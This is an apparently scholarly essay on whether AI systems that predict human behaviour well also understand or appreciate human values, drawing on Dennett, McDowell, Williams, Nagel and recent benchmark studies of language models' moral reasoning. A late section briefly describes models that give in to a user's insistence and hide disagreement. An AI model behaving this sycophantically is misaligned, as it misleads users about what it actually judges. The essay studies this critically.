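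They also wouldn't show whether selling the house releases her. If her friend had said "until the house is sold", we could predict from a very detailed account of her brain that she would stop going after the sale, but only as another fact about how her brain responds to certain sounds. Similarly, the state of a pocket calculator's circuits explains why it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, and would explain equally well why it displayed 5 if it had a fault. We need arithmetic to explain why 4 is the right answer.

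The history of a value can still affect how much weight its reasons deserve. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. If the woman became convinced that her sense of obligation was only a leftover from trading among her ancestors, she might take it less seriously. But to judge whether she should, she would have to ask whether this history casts doubt on the reason she already had, which is that her friend relies on her. Someone who knew the history but not that reason couldn't answer the question.

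### The argument

These cases support a short argument against assuming that better prediction brings understanding with it.

1. Predicting what people will do requires only reliable correlations between what the predictor can observe and what people go on to do.
2. Understanding why people value something requires a grasp of their reasons.
3. A predictor can have the correlations without that grasp.
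4. So getting better at prediction does not entail getting better at understanding why.

"Correlations" must include the Martians' laws of physics and the entries in a table. The second premise only spells out what it means to understand why, so the argument depends mostly on the third. The observer of the white smoke is an everyday instance of it, and GPT-4's forecasts of social science experiments may be another. Bickley warns that the forecasts may reflect sophisticated pattern-matching rather than insight into what motivates people, and notes that the model might help somebody pick out the posts most likely to put people off vaccination. A propagandist could use such a ranking without knowing why the posts worked. Bickley also cites the scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who call it an "illusion of understanding" when an AI's useful output leads people to overestimate what anyone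 has understood.

But these examples cover a narrow range of predictions. The observer in Rome would predict wrongly if the cardinals changed the colour of their signal, or if the smoke came from an accidental fire. Only the Martians and the table can predict people in every situation without understanding their reasons, and no one could build either.

That is no objection to the conclusion, because a single possible case is enough to refute an entailment, but it does limit how much we can learn from the conclusion. Being a professional basketball player doesn't entail being tall, yet most professional players are tall. Likewise, prediction and understanding could rise together in every machine that people ever make, and the argument would still be sound.

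### The patterns the Martians miss

Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what all these ways of ordering shares have in common, they have missed a pattern. Similarly, the woman could keep her promise by getting to the garden on foot, by bus or in a neighbour's car.

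Dennett illustrates this loss with a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs Gardner asks the caller for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking at a junction that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

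So far this agrees with the argument, since the Martians predict perfectly but still miss something. It becomes an objection once we ask what counts as a prediction. Someone who wants to know what the woman will do might ask, "Will she keep her promise this week?" The Martians can give the position of every molecule, but they can't answer that question until they know which arrangements of molecules amount to keeping a promise. If predicting people means answering such questions, the first premise looks false, because correlations among particles aren't enough to answer them.

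Using the intentional stance also takes more than a vocabulary of beliefs and desires. Dennett's forecaster starts by attributing the desires any creature ought to have, such as those for food and comfort, and needs a special explanation before attributing a strange one. Wanting to weed a dead person's flower beds in the rain is strange enough to need an explanation, which would have to include the promise.

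I think this objection works against the Martians as predictors of actions, but it doesn't show that predicting people requires understanding their reasons. A forecaster could treat a promise as just a remark after which people tend to do what they mentioned, and would still usually predict correctly what they do. Block's lookup table is a harder case for the objection, because it answers questions about promises in plain English without having any concepts.

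The Martians' ignorance may also be easy to correct. Dennett points out that beings who communicate and make bets must see themselves as having beliefs and desires. So the Martians must already have these concepts and have only failed to apply them to us.

### What a predictor with limited memory has to learn

Real predictors have limited memory, which may force them to represent people's reasons. Suppose that 20 circumstances, such as rain, illness or an objection from the new owner, affect whether the woman goes, and that each either holds or doesn't. A table with an entry for every combination needs 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. With 40 circumstances, it needs about a trillion. A predictor could instead store the fact that she promised to look after the garden until the house was sold, along with some general knowledge of what promises require and what excuses people from keeping them.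 That takes far less memory, and the general knowledge also helps predict what other people who make promises will do.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions usually takes far fewer. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that people learn their own models of the world by extracting such patterns from what they sense.

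Recognising a high-level pattern can make prediction take far less computation. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. In principle, a computer built out of patterns on the grid could play chess against itself, though Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a construction of this sort. Someone who applied the rule to each cell would predict the whole grid perfectly and might never suspect that a game was going on, while someone who recognised the game could often work out the next move in their head.

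In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. He accepts that predictive power alone doesn't pick out human values. A model that simulated every molecule of some people would contain their values, just as the people do, but nothing would mark where those values were in the model. The same holds for trees in a simulated forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or some other simple component, that responds to trees.

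Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. An observer across the field can't detect the effect of a molecule's exact position in the trunk, because the motion of the air in between drowns it out. A system that can't track every molecule has to rely on such summaries. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different systems will arrive at much the same summaries, so a machine's concepts should often match ours.

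"Human" should be one of these summaries, and Wentworth expects people's values to be part of it, as branching patterns are part of what we know about trees. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He has since narrowed the claim to the things people care about, and is undecided about the values themselves. Under the narrower claim, a machine would acquire concepts of gardens, friends and perhaps promises, but it might have no simple representation of what the promise means to the woman.

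The pressure to compress seems to me the best reason to expect prediction and understanding to grow together in practice, though that pressure has limits. Simulating people molecule by molecule is unrealistic, since a human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and storing one byte for each would take more computer storage than exists in the world.

How much a predictor should store depends on what it has to predict. If it only has to forecast ordinary Thursdays, the rule "she goes unless she is ill" is shorter than an explanation that includes a friend's reliance, and nearly as accurate. A subtle point about who can release someone from a promise might improve one forecast in a million, so a predictor short of memory would do better to leave it out. But those rare cases are the ones that distinguish understanding the reason from following a rule of thumb.

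Greater intelligence could also weaken the pressure. Wentworth's argument assumes that real systems have limited capacity, and a superintelligence might have room for many regularities that people have to summarise. It might find better summaries too. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to discover patterns so much more accurate that scientists would stop talking about beliefs and desires. Dennett allows that this could happen but would bet against it, because a description that tracks nearly every neuron would take too much work to use.

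There may be more than one excellent compression of a person's behaviour. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella in different ways. Each predicts her well and treats the failures as noise. They sometimes disagree about something important, and neither is right more often in the long run. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which interpretation is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned explanations that make identical predictions, but Brown and Jones can be equally accurate while predicting different things. A machine forced to compress might adopt Brown's account of Ella's reasons even though Ella would recognise herself in Jones's.

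### Whether right answers are enough

We find out whether people understand promises by asking them about cases. If someone gives the right verdict on the hired gardener, the neighbour's heart attack and the sale of the house, and also on unfamiliar and impossible cases, it is hard to say what their understanding lacks. A perfect predictor knows what the woman would do and say in all these cases, so perhaps it already understands promises.

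One problem with this reply is that a perfect predictor also predicts people's mistakes. Suppose the friend left a letter releasing the woman from her promise if her health failed, but the woman has forgotten the letter. The predictor forecasts that she will go to the garden despite a fever and insist that she has to. A person who understood the promise and had read the letter would tell her to go back to bed. Similarly, someone can learn to predict a beginner's chess blunders without knowing that they are blunders. The predictor could also forecast what the woman would say if she remembered the letter, but someone would still have to know that this is the forecast that matters.

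Block's table raises another problem for the reply, because the table would understand promises if right answers were enough. Block credits Dennett with an amendment that counts sensible responses only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search. Block objects that this gives up the original idea, since it makes intelligence depend on how a system produces its answers. He also describes a machine that would satisfy the amendment. It calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and controls a robot accordingly. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, an extra hour of conversation need not cause an exponential explosion.

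Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. He says the same of machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology, though he admits that he hasn't fully argued for that. His verdict becomes less convincing as the simulation moves from particles to neurons to psychology. A simulation of the woman's psychology would contain a description of how she reasons about promises, and would work out where that reasoning leads in a new case. Block compares such a machine to a robot containing a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a Chinese manual of somebody's psychology, giving the right replies without understanding the questions. But if understanding why is the ability to give people's reasons and apply them correctly, the whole system can do a large part of it, even though the tiny person may have no idea what a promise is and the system may lack appreciation.

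For machines that people can actually build, it is more useful to ask how far right answers are evidence of understanding. Block describes a man who seems to be a genius because he can play two grandmasters at once, when in fact he is passing each one's moves to the other. Once we know this, his good moves are no longer evidence of skill. Similarly, a model that has read a thousand discussions of deathbed promises may be repeating other people's judgments about them without understanding the reasons.

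Cases that nobody has written about are a better test of whether a machine understands people's reasons. Block's table would be too large for any machine to store, so a machine that predicted people well across a wide range of new cases would have to use something much more compact. Understanding people's reasons is the most compact method we know of that would work, so success in these cases would be evidence of understanding. So far, though, language models have improved most clearly at forecasting how groups of people answer familiar kinds of question, where a predictor can do best using correlations alone.

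## Whether an outsider can appreciate human values

A machine that could give people's reasons and apply them correctly to new cases might still not appreciate their values, like an anthropologist who can tell what a taboo forbids but sees no point in it. To appreciate a value, the machine would also have to see those reasons as reasons and see what is good about the thing people value. One argument that outsiders can't do this is that nobody can properly apply the words people use for what they value without seeing the point of those words. Another starts from experiences, such as pain and grief, that a machine may never have.

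### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call concepts such as *cruel*, *brave* and *tactful* "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a remark tactful says what it was like and also praises it. R. M. Hare thought the description and the evaluation could be separated. On his view, "that was tactful" means roughly that the remark had certain neutral qualities and that the speaker approves of it for having them. An outsider could then learn the neutral qualities and apply the word just as the locals do, without sharing their approval.

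John McDowell rejected this view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). It can be tactful to praise a host's burnt dinner, to pretend not to notice that one colleague has been crying, or to ask another straight away what is wrong. A camera and a microphone would record nothing that these acts obviously share, and tactless people do the same things at the wrong moments. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in tact unless they also differ in some neutral respect. But he points out, in a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, that there may still be no neutral way to group together exactly the tactful acts. Simon Blackburn called concepts of this kind "shapeless".

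*Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs a thought experiment of McDowell's in which an observer tries to predict when the members of a community will apply their word for some virtue. McDowell allows that the observer needn't share the community's admiration for the virtue, but doubts that the observer could always succeed "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". If the acts the word covers have nothing in common except what people admire in them, someone who ignores the admiration can't tell which new acts it covers.

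McDowell's earlier paper *Virtue and Reason* (1979) explains why he expects no formula to capture such concepts. Suppose we define kindness as attention to other people's feelings, and a teacher has to award a prize that one child has won and another badly wants. Giving it to the wrong child would prevent some tears, but the winner has a right to it, and a kind teacher sees that this matters more. So we can't apply "kind" properly without knowing something about fairness, and other cases will require an understanding of courage, honesty and so on without limit. McDowell thinks that however carefully someone drafts the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some case.

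McDowell also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and believes he is carrying on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted both our rule and his. McDowell argues that our confidence that our neighbours won't do this, which he doesn't challenge, rests on a shared human nature and way of life, which lead us to find the same things similar, funny or insulting. This shared background also lets a child learn a word like "kind" from a few examples and a little talk about them. An outsider who found different things similar might learn something else from the same lesson.

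### Is there really no pattern?

Hare replied that a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness can still recognise the qualities that others call kind, and predict that they will use the word for somebody with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes these qualities are neutral, which is the point in dispute. The hard-bitten person is also a poor example of somebody who has no idea why anyone would admire kindness, because he has usually grown up among people who value it and may understand what they like about it without being moved.

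However, neutral descriptions do guide moral judgement. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. An outsider who knew only about the promise and the number of deaths could learn to predict all three judgements.

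Some thick concepts may also have more shape than others. According to Blomberg, Blackburn thinks that "courageous" has a fairly clear descriptive core, since it applies to people who overcome dangers that would daunt others, but that "funny" has none. This seems right, because we could give an outsider a usable first lesson in spotting courage, but nobody has described what makes things funny in neutral terms that would let a humourless person pick out the good jokes. Blackburn adds that concepts with a pattern are easier to teach, so we should expect most concepts in use to have one.

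Väyrynen's more fundamental objection is that if value words lack a neutral pattern, many other words probably lack a similar one. Perhaps all cases of belief, for example, have nothing in common that we can describe without mentioning minds. Shapelessness would then be common in language and not special to values. A machine that had learned to recognise beliefs would already have overcome this kind of obstacle.

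### The sympathetic observer

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), agrees with McDowell that an observer can't pick up a thick concept merely as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. But he thinks an insightful observer can learn to use the concept without sharing the values of the people who use it. She has to grasp in imagination what he calls its "evaluative point", the interest that leads people to draw the distinction where they do. She can then report what they say, anticipate what they will say next, and even join in their discussions, though the concept still isn't her own.

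Williams compares this with school slang. Suppose the pupils call a building "Weeds", and by their rule only members of the school may use the name. A visitor can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but if a pupil says it, she can report that he said so and that what he said is true. An anthropologist is in a similar position when the headman applies a local word of praise to a boy. She may recognise that he has applied it correctly and still be unwilling to apply it herself. The comparison isn't exact, because the visitor has another name for the building, while the anthropologist may have no word of her own that picks out the same boys.

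Blomberg complains that neither Williams nor McDowell explains how grasping the point of a concept in imagination differs from accepting it. An atheist historian of the sixteenth century may illustrate the difference. She can tell which opinions a bishop of the time would have called heresy, including some that nobody held. She knows that heresy mattered to him because he thought a false belief could damn people, and she could argue his side against another bishop. But when one of her students says something odd about the Trinity, it doesn't occur to her that his soul is in danger. She understands heresy as more than a list of forbidden opinions without sharing the bishop's values.

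It is less clear whether she appreciates what the bishop valued. She sees what would be good about stopping heresy if souls were at stake, but she doesn't believe that they are. An outsider doesn't need to share a belief like that to appreciate what the woman who tends her dead friend's garden values. Somebody who has never made a promise to a dying person, and never would, can see something good in keeping a promise that a friend relied on. If Williams is right, the anthropologist who judges how the taboo applies to new cases must also understand more of its point than she admits.

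McDowell also allows, in a note to *Virtue and Reason*, that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has "a sufficient affinity" with their own. Williams complains that McDowell doesn't develop this possibility and ignores conflicts between cultures. Williams notes that McDowell's main example in a discussion of Aristotle is kindness, which wasn't one of Aristotle's virtues. Modern readers of Aristotle are outsiders, and they still learn from him.

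### What machine learning adds

Machines can now learn categories that nobody has defined. For example, a neural network can learn to sort remarks into tactful and tactless ones. It turns each remark into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until most of the tactful examples fall on one side of a boundary. The network then classifies a new remark as tactful if it falls on that side. Its builders usually can't extract a definition of tact from the trained network.

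Philosophers were interested in this possibility well before language models. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, thinks that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. Critics said that nobody could then learn moral concepts from examples, because the examples wouldn't be similar in the way a learner needs. Dancy rejected that inference in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), and according to Blomberg he used neural networks to show how a learner could master a concept whose examples lack that similarity. Later experiments made the idea less speculative. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) found that the language models of the time could already predict, though incompletely, how people would judge short scenarios about justice, duties and virtues. Newer models predict Americans' average ratings of everyday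 manners better than almost any individual's own ratings do.

That is good evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot follow thick concepts, but it is hard to say how much these models are outsiders. McDowell's observer makes no attempt to understand what people admire, whereas a language model learns "cruel" from texts in which people also write about victims, excuses, revenge and remorse, so its training data is full of evidence about the concept's point. A fairer test of McDowell's claim would be to train a network only on neutral descriptions of movements and sounds, with a label saying whether people called each act cruel, and then test it on unfamiliar acts. If it did well, cruel acts would share a pattern that can be described neutrally, though perhaps one too complicated for us to state. If only models trained on the richer texts did well, that would support Williams, since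 they might have succeeded by picking up the concept's point.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that the way a neural network learns concepts is less alien than it looks, because people also apply concepts by following usage rather than a rule. A rule would need a further rule for applying it, and so on forever. This answers the objection that a network doesn't know the definition of cruelty, since people don't know it either. But it doesn't show that a network and a person who agree today will agree about the next case.

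### New cases and disputed ones

Suppose a network has learned from a thousand acts that people have sorted into cruel and not cruel, and it must now sort twenty new ones. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to do this, all consistent with the examples. Most would strike us as absurd, and a well-trained network would avoid them too. But its choice depends on its design and training, whereas people's choices, according to McDowell, depend on what they share as human beings. The network and people can give the same answers for different reasons where examples are plentiful, but their answers are more likely to differ where examples are scarce.

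Suppose a company builds a program that imitates the woman's friend, using the thousands of messages she left. There are few precedents for this. The woman tells the program that she is tired, and it replies, in exactly her friend's manner, that she needn't look after the garden any more. Someone who has learned that a friend can release you from a promise might conclude that the woman is free to stop, but someone who understands why the friend's word counts will notice that the friend hasn't spoken. The reply may be evidence of what the friend would have said, and the woman might reasonably give it some weight, but that is a different reason for stopping from having been released.

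A machine could predict perfectly how people would judge a disputed case without judging the case itself. Suppose a dying man asks his brother whether their father ever forgave him, and the brother truthfully says no. A correct forecast that 55 per cent of people would call this cruel and 45 per cent would call it honest doesn't settle whether it was cruel. McDowell observes that people who disagree about such a case eventually run out of arguments and say something like "But don't you see?" They can still persuade each other without proof, by describing the case differently or recalling what the word "cruel" is for. One of them might point out that the dying man had asked the same question all his life and had always been told a kind lie. We would have more reason to think a machine saw what was at issue if it found such a description for itself and changed its verdict when somebody offered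 a better one.

A model's agreement with a user is weaker evidence that it understands the user's values than it seems. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that when both call something fair, they may mean different things by the word. If the model changes its mind and gives a reason, the user can find out what it meant. If it gives in because the user insists, the disagreement is only hidden. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which also draws on Wittgenstein, sets a stricter test. It argues that following a rule takes more than producing answers that fit a pattern, because it requires a practice in which others can question and correct what one does. Developers and users constantly correct models, so models don't obviously fail this test, but a model that accepts wrong corrections as readily as right ones isn't being held to the rule.

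### Mary, the bat and becoming a parent

Even a machine that handled all these cases well might lack something that only experience can give. Frank Jackson's Mary, from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that Mary gains no new fact, only new abilities to recognise, remember and imagine the colour. On either account, Mary lacked something while she was in the room, and she may have needed it to appreciate why people stop to look at a sunset.

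Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) describes a wider gap than Mary's. Bats find their way by listening for echoes. When Nagel imagines hanging upside down and catching insects in his mouth, he learns at most what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. He adds that intelligent Martians would have the same trouble understanding us, and would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human.

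L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. A childless man can find out that parents sleep badly and that most of them say it is worth it. But he can't work out beforehand what his own child would be worth to him, partly because becoming a father would change what he values. A machine that studied parents from outside would be in his position permanently. The comparison is limited, because Paul is concerned with what the man can know about his own future. He can already know that other parents would give up nearly anything for their children, and he can understand many of their reasons.

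Experience may matter more for some values than for others. What is bad about pain seems to be mostly how it feels. Describing its effects, such as lost sleep and difficulty concentrating, doesn't capture this, because a loud alarm has the same effects. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), studied people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. These people rated the painfulness of injuries described in words much as others did, and were about as good at reading pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries without faces or cries, they rated the pain lower than others did. What they had learned from other people helped them judge pain from descriptions and faces, but wasn't enough when they had to judge from the injury alone. They had also felt fear and sadness, which a machine may never have felt.

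Reasons are a larger part of grief. Someone who has never lost anyone can understand that a widow misses her husband himself rather than his qualities, so an equally pleasant man would not replace him. Friendship may depend even less on any single feeling. Much of its value lies in what friends do and remember together, such as taking each other's side or laughing at a twenty-year-old joke. A good description can convey a lot of this, but a person who had never enjoyed anybody's company might understand every word and still wonder why people bother with friendship.

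### Learning from fiction and testimony

People can appreciate values they have never lived by. Few readers of the *Iliad* would choose a short life with glory over a long one without it, but many can see why the choice tempts Achilles. C. S. Lewis's account of mourning his wife begins, "No one ever told me that grief felt so like fear." Readers who have never been bereaved learn something from that sentence because they have been afraid. David Hume suggested that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. Fiction and testimony seem to work in much the same way, by helping people imagine experiences close to those they have had.

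A language model learns from more testimony about grief than any person could read. It can get a great deal out of this testimony if testimony works mainly by setting out reasons and connections, but not if it works mainly by reviving what readers have felt, because a machine that has never felt anything has no feelings to revive. Testimony probably does both, in proportions that differ between pain and friendship. Nagel thought that a better vocabulary might one day explain some of the structure of sight to a person blind from birth, though he thought comparisons such as red being like the sound of a trumpet were of little use. A machine might likewise learn the whole structure of grief, including that it comes in waves, fades and returns on anniversaries, without knowing what grief feels like.

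### Would growth widen the distance?

A self-improving machine might come to understand the world so differently from us that our values no longer made sense to it. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that souls don't exist, which leaves its goal undefined. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal we state in today's concepts, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

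He traces all our value words, from "delicious" to "good", to the preferences that evolution gave us, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously. To define goodness fully, the machine would have to give a value to every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe. There are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of these arrangements. Most contain no planets or people, and nobody knows how good those would be.

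The example of souls is more persuasive than the general claim. "Soul" fails because it refers to something that, in Tegmark's story, doesn't exist. "Promise" doesn't fail in that way, since the woman did say something to her friend, and her friend relied on it. We can't define a promise in terms of particles, but we can't define soup or a traffic jam that way either, and physicists can still recognize both. Väyrynen argues that if value words have no pattern in neutral terms, neither do a wide variety of ordinary words. A machine that gave up every such concept would then lose many that have nothing to do with values.

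Tegmark's worry is better founded for situations that a powerful machine could create. If such a machine could copy people, it might make two of the woman, both of whom would remember promising to look after the garden. If only one went on Thursday, our concept of a promise wouldn't clearly settle whether the other had broken her word, because the concept developed among people who couldn't be in two places at once. A superintelligence might meet such cases every day, and its way of settling them might seem to us like writing 1004 after 1000 when adding 2.

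Reflection can also weaken a concept that works well. Williams imagines a society whose members never question their thick concepts. Because they apply these concepts carefully and correct their mistakes, he thinks they may know, for instance, that a certain boy has a quality they admire. If they begin to ask whether they should admire that quality, they may stop using the concept and so lose that knowledge. Williams concludes that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge." A mind that reflected far more than we do might give up many more of our concepts.

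But someone can give up a concept and still understand what people saw in it. A historian who has no use for "heresy" in her own life can still explain why a bishop cared about it. Tegmark's machine could likewise stop believing in souls and still see something good in praying for the dead, as a way of staying loyal to people who can no longer ask for anything. Its old goal would still be undefined, so Tegmark's argument remains a problem for anyone who wants the machine to keep pursuing that goal.

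On a more hopeful view, a machine would understand us better as its intelligence grew, because a mind that knows more can relate to more of human life. Someone who has studied ten societies usually finds the eleventh easier to understand, and a machine could study every society that has left a record. Greater knowledge also doesn't stop adults from appreciating what a six-year-old sees in a good stick, because they remember wanting one.

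The machine has no childhood of that kind to remember. McDowell held that appreciating a way of thinking from outside requires an affinity between it and one's own, which knowledge alone may not supply. A machine that could restore a lost companion from a backup would have little in its own existence that resembled bereavement, and the more capable it became, the fewer irreplaceable things it might have. It could come to know more about grief than any human while having less and less to compare it with. But a machine that could permanently lose something, such as a long collaboration with one particular person, could start from that loss in trying to appreciate grief.

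## Tests of moral understanding in current models

If a machine did well on cases that nobody has written about, that would be good evidence that it understands people's reasons. Several research groups have recently tested language models for this ability. Their tests cover only moral values, so they leave out much of what people care about, such as music and good company. None of the tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026.

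The tests need a standard. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it would be wrong for the woman to abandon her dead friend's garden, because her friend relied on her promise and never released her from it. On Hills's account, someone who understands why it would be wrong accepts both the judgement and the reason for it, and can usually do six things:

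1. follow another person's explanation of why it would be wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it would be wrong when told about the promise and the friend's reliance on it;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a man who wants to sell a piano he promised his dying brother to keep for a niece;
5. give the right reason when told only that abandoning the garden would be wrong;
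6. give the right reason when told only that selling the piano would be wrong.

A person can have one of these abilities and largely lack another. Hills cites Peter, a character from the work of the philosopher Karen Jones, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Peter has some of the first ability, since he can sometimes see why a man's conduct was sexist when women explain it to him. He has little of the fourth, since he can't work out whether the next subtle case is sexist.

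A person can also know a moral truth without understanding it, by taking someone's word for it. If a trusted friend says eating meat is wrong and gives no reason, Hills allows that you may come to know that it is wrong. But you couldn't explain why, or work out whether eating eggs is wrong too. Understanding is more like knowing how to swim, which takes practice. A language model has read millions of moral verdicts that it could repeat, but it has also had something like practice, because its training made it repeatedly guess how people's explanations continue.

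Some philosophers think Hills's list is incomplete. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience is important in acquiring it. That objection matters most for appreciation. When the question is whether a machine understands why an act is right or wrong, the list has the advantage that researchers can test for everything on it.

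### Right answers and the reasons for them

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Hills similarly argues that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

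Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that we can't safely infer competence from a language model's good answers to moral questions, as we usually do with people, because the model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling reasoning from reproduction the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that models have essentially memorised the internet. Their training data therefore includes the moral puzzles that psychologists and philosophers use, along with commentary on the answers.

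The paper recommends testing models on questions they can't have seen, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. It also recommends changing the wording and format of each question, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Its last recommendation is to swap relevant and irrelevant details in and out. It matters whether a man lies to his wife to hide an affair or a surprise party, but not whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. May doesn't think current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

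A model that gave the right reasons and conclusions in every new case would have most of the abilities on Hills's list, so it would be odd to call it a mere imitation. The facsimile problem is more useful for making predictions. If a model is copying, it should do worse where its training texts give little guidance, and its stated reasons should sometimes be unrelated to its answers.

### Noticing what matters

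A published moral dilemma makes the morally relevant facts easier to find, because it leaves out incidental details such as the weather and uses words such as "steal" and "lie". In the woman's diary, the promise might appear once, between the price of compost and a complaint about the buses.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can find the relevant details for themselves. They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why each matters, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Members of the public did the same, and nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

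On 12 published dilemmas, the models did as well as people or better at every task. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out the relevant features, on a scale where people score 0. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a person's about 58 per cent of the time.

Kilov and colleagues then adapted 12 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for picking out the relevant features of these stories, so raters would prefer its answer to a person's only about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. All six models still did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they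 had found and combining them into a conclusion.

This result mainly concerns the ability to give the right explanation in a new case, and it is roughly what we would expect from an imitator, since models have read a great deal about the published dilemmas. But the human answers may also have been better the second time. In each experiment, the researchers picked the best human answer to each case from the handful they had collected, and compared every model's answer with it. It is also unclear how well the raters could judge moral reasoning, because they didn't rate professional philosophers' answers above the general public's. More capable models had no obvious advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the six, did worst at picking out what mattered.

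Seth Lazar, who worked on this study, has since argued that reports of models' failures at moral reasoning are overstated. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote scoring guides, each listing 10 to 30 points to look for in an analysis. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent when they wrote analyses in their own way. However, nobody had measured how people would score on the same task, and a sensible answer to a moral question rarely mentions everything that could be relevant.

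Zhu and Lazar therefore had the models write the guides, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the guides by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6, 88.0 and 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' guides, according to an AI judge. In a wider comparison of 11 models, points that only a model made outnumbered points that only a philosopher made by 2.26 to 1. Most of this surplus was advice on how to reason well, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers made slightly more points that the models missed (917) than the models made that the philosophers missed (878).

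This is good evidence that models can name the considerations that bear on a dilemma, which is a large part of giving an explanation. It doesn't contradict the results on the unpublished stories, because MoReBench also uses carefully prepared dilemmas, whereas the models had trouble noticing what mattered in the stories.

However, much smaller models did nearly as well. A Llama model with eight billion parameters captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one with three billion captured 81.2 per cent. Perhaps models learn moral considerations early, so that greater capability adds little. Or the task may be too easy. A model could write that a good answer considers everyone affected without understanding the dilemma, and that point would fit almost any guide. Researchers could check this by scoring the guide a model wrote for one dilemma against the philosophers' guide for another.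 If it still captured most of their points, the high scores would be weak evidence of moral understanding.

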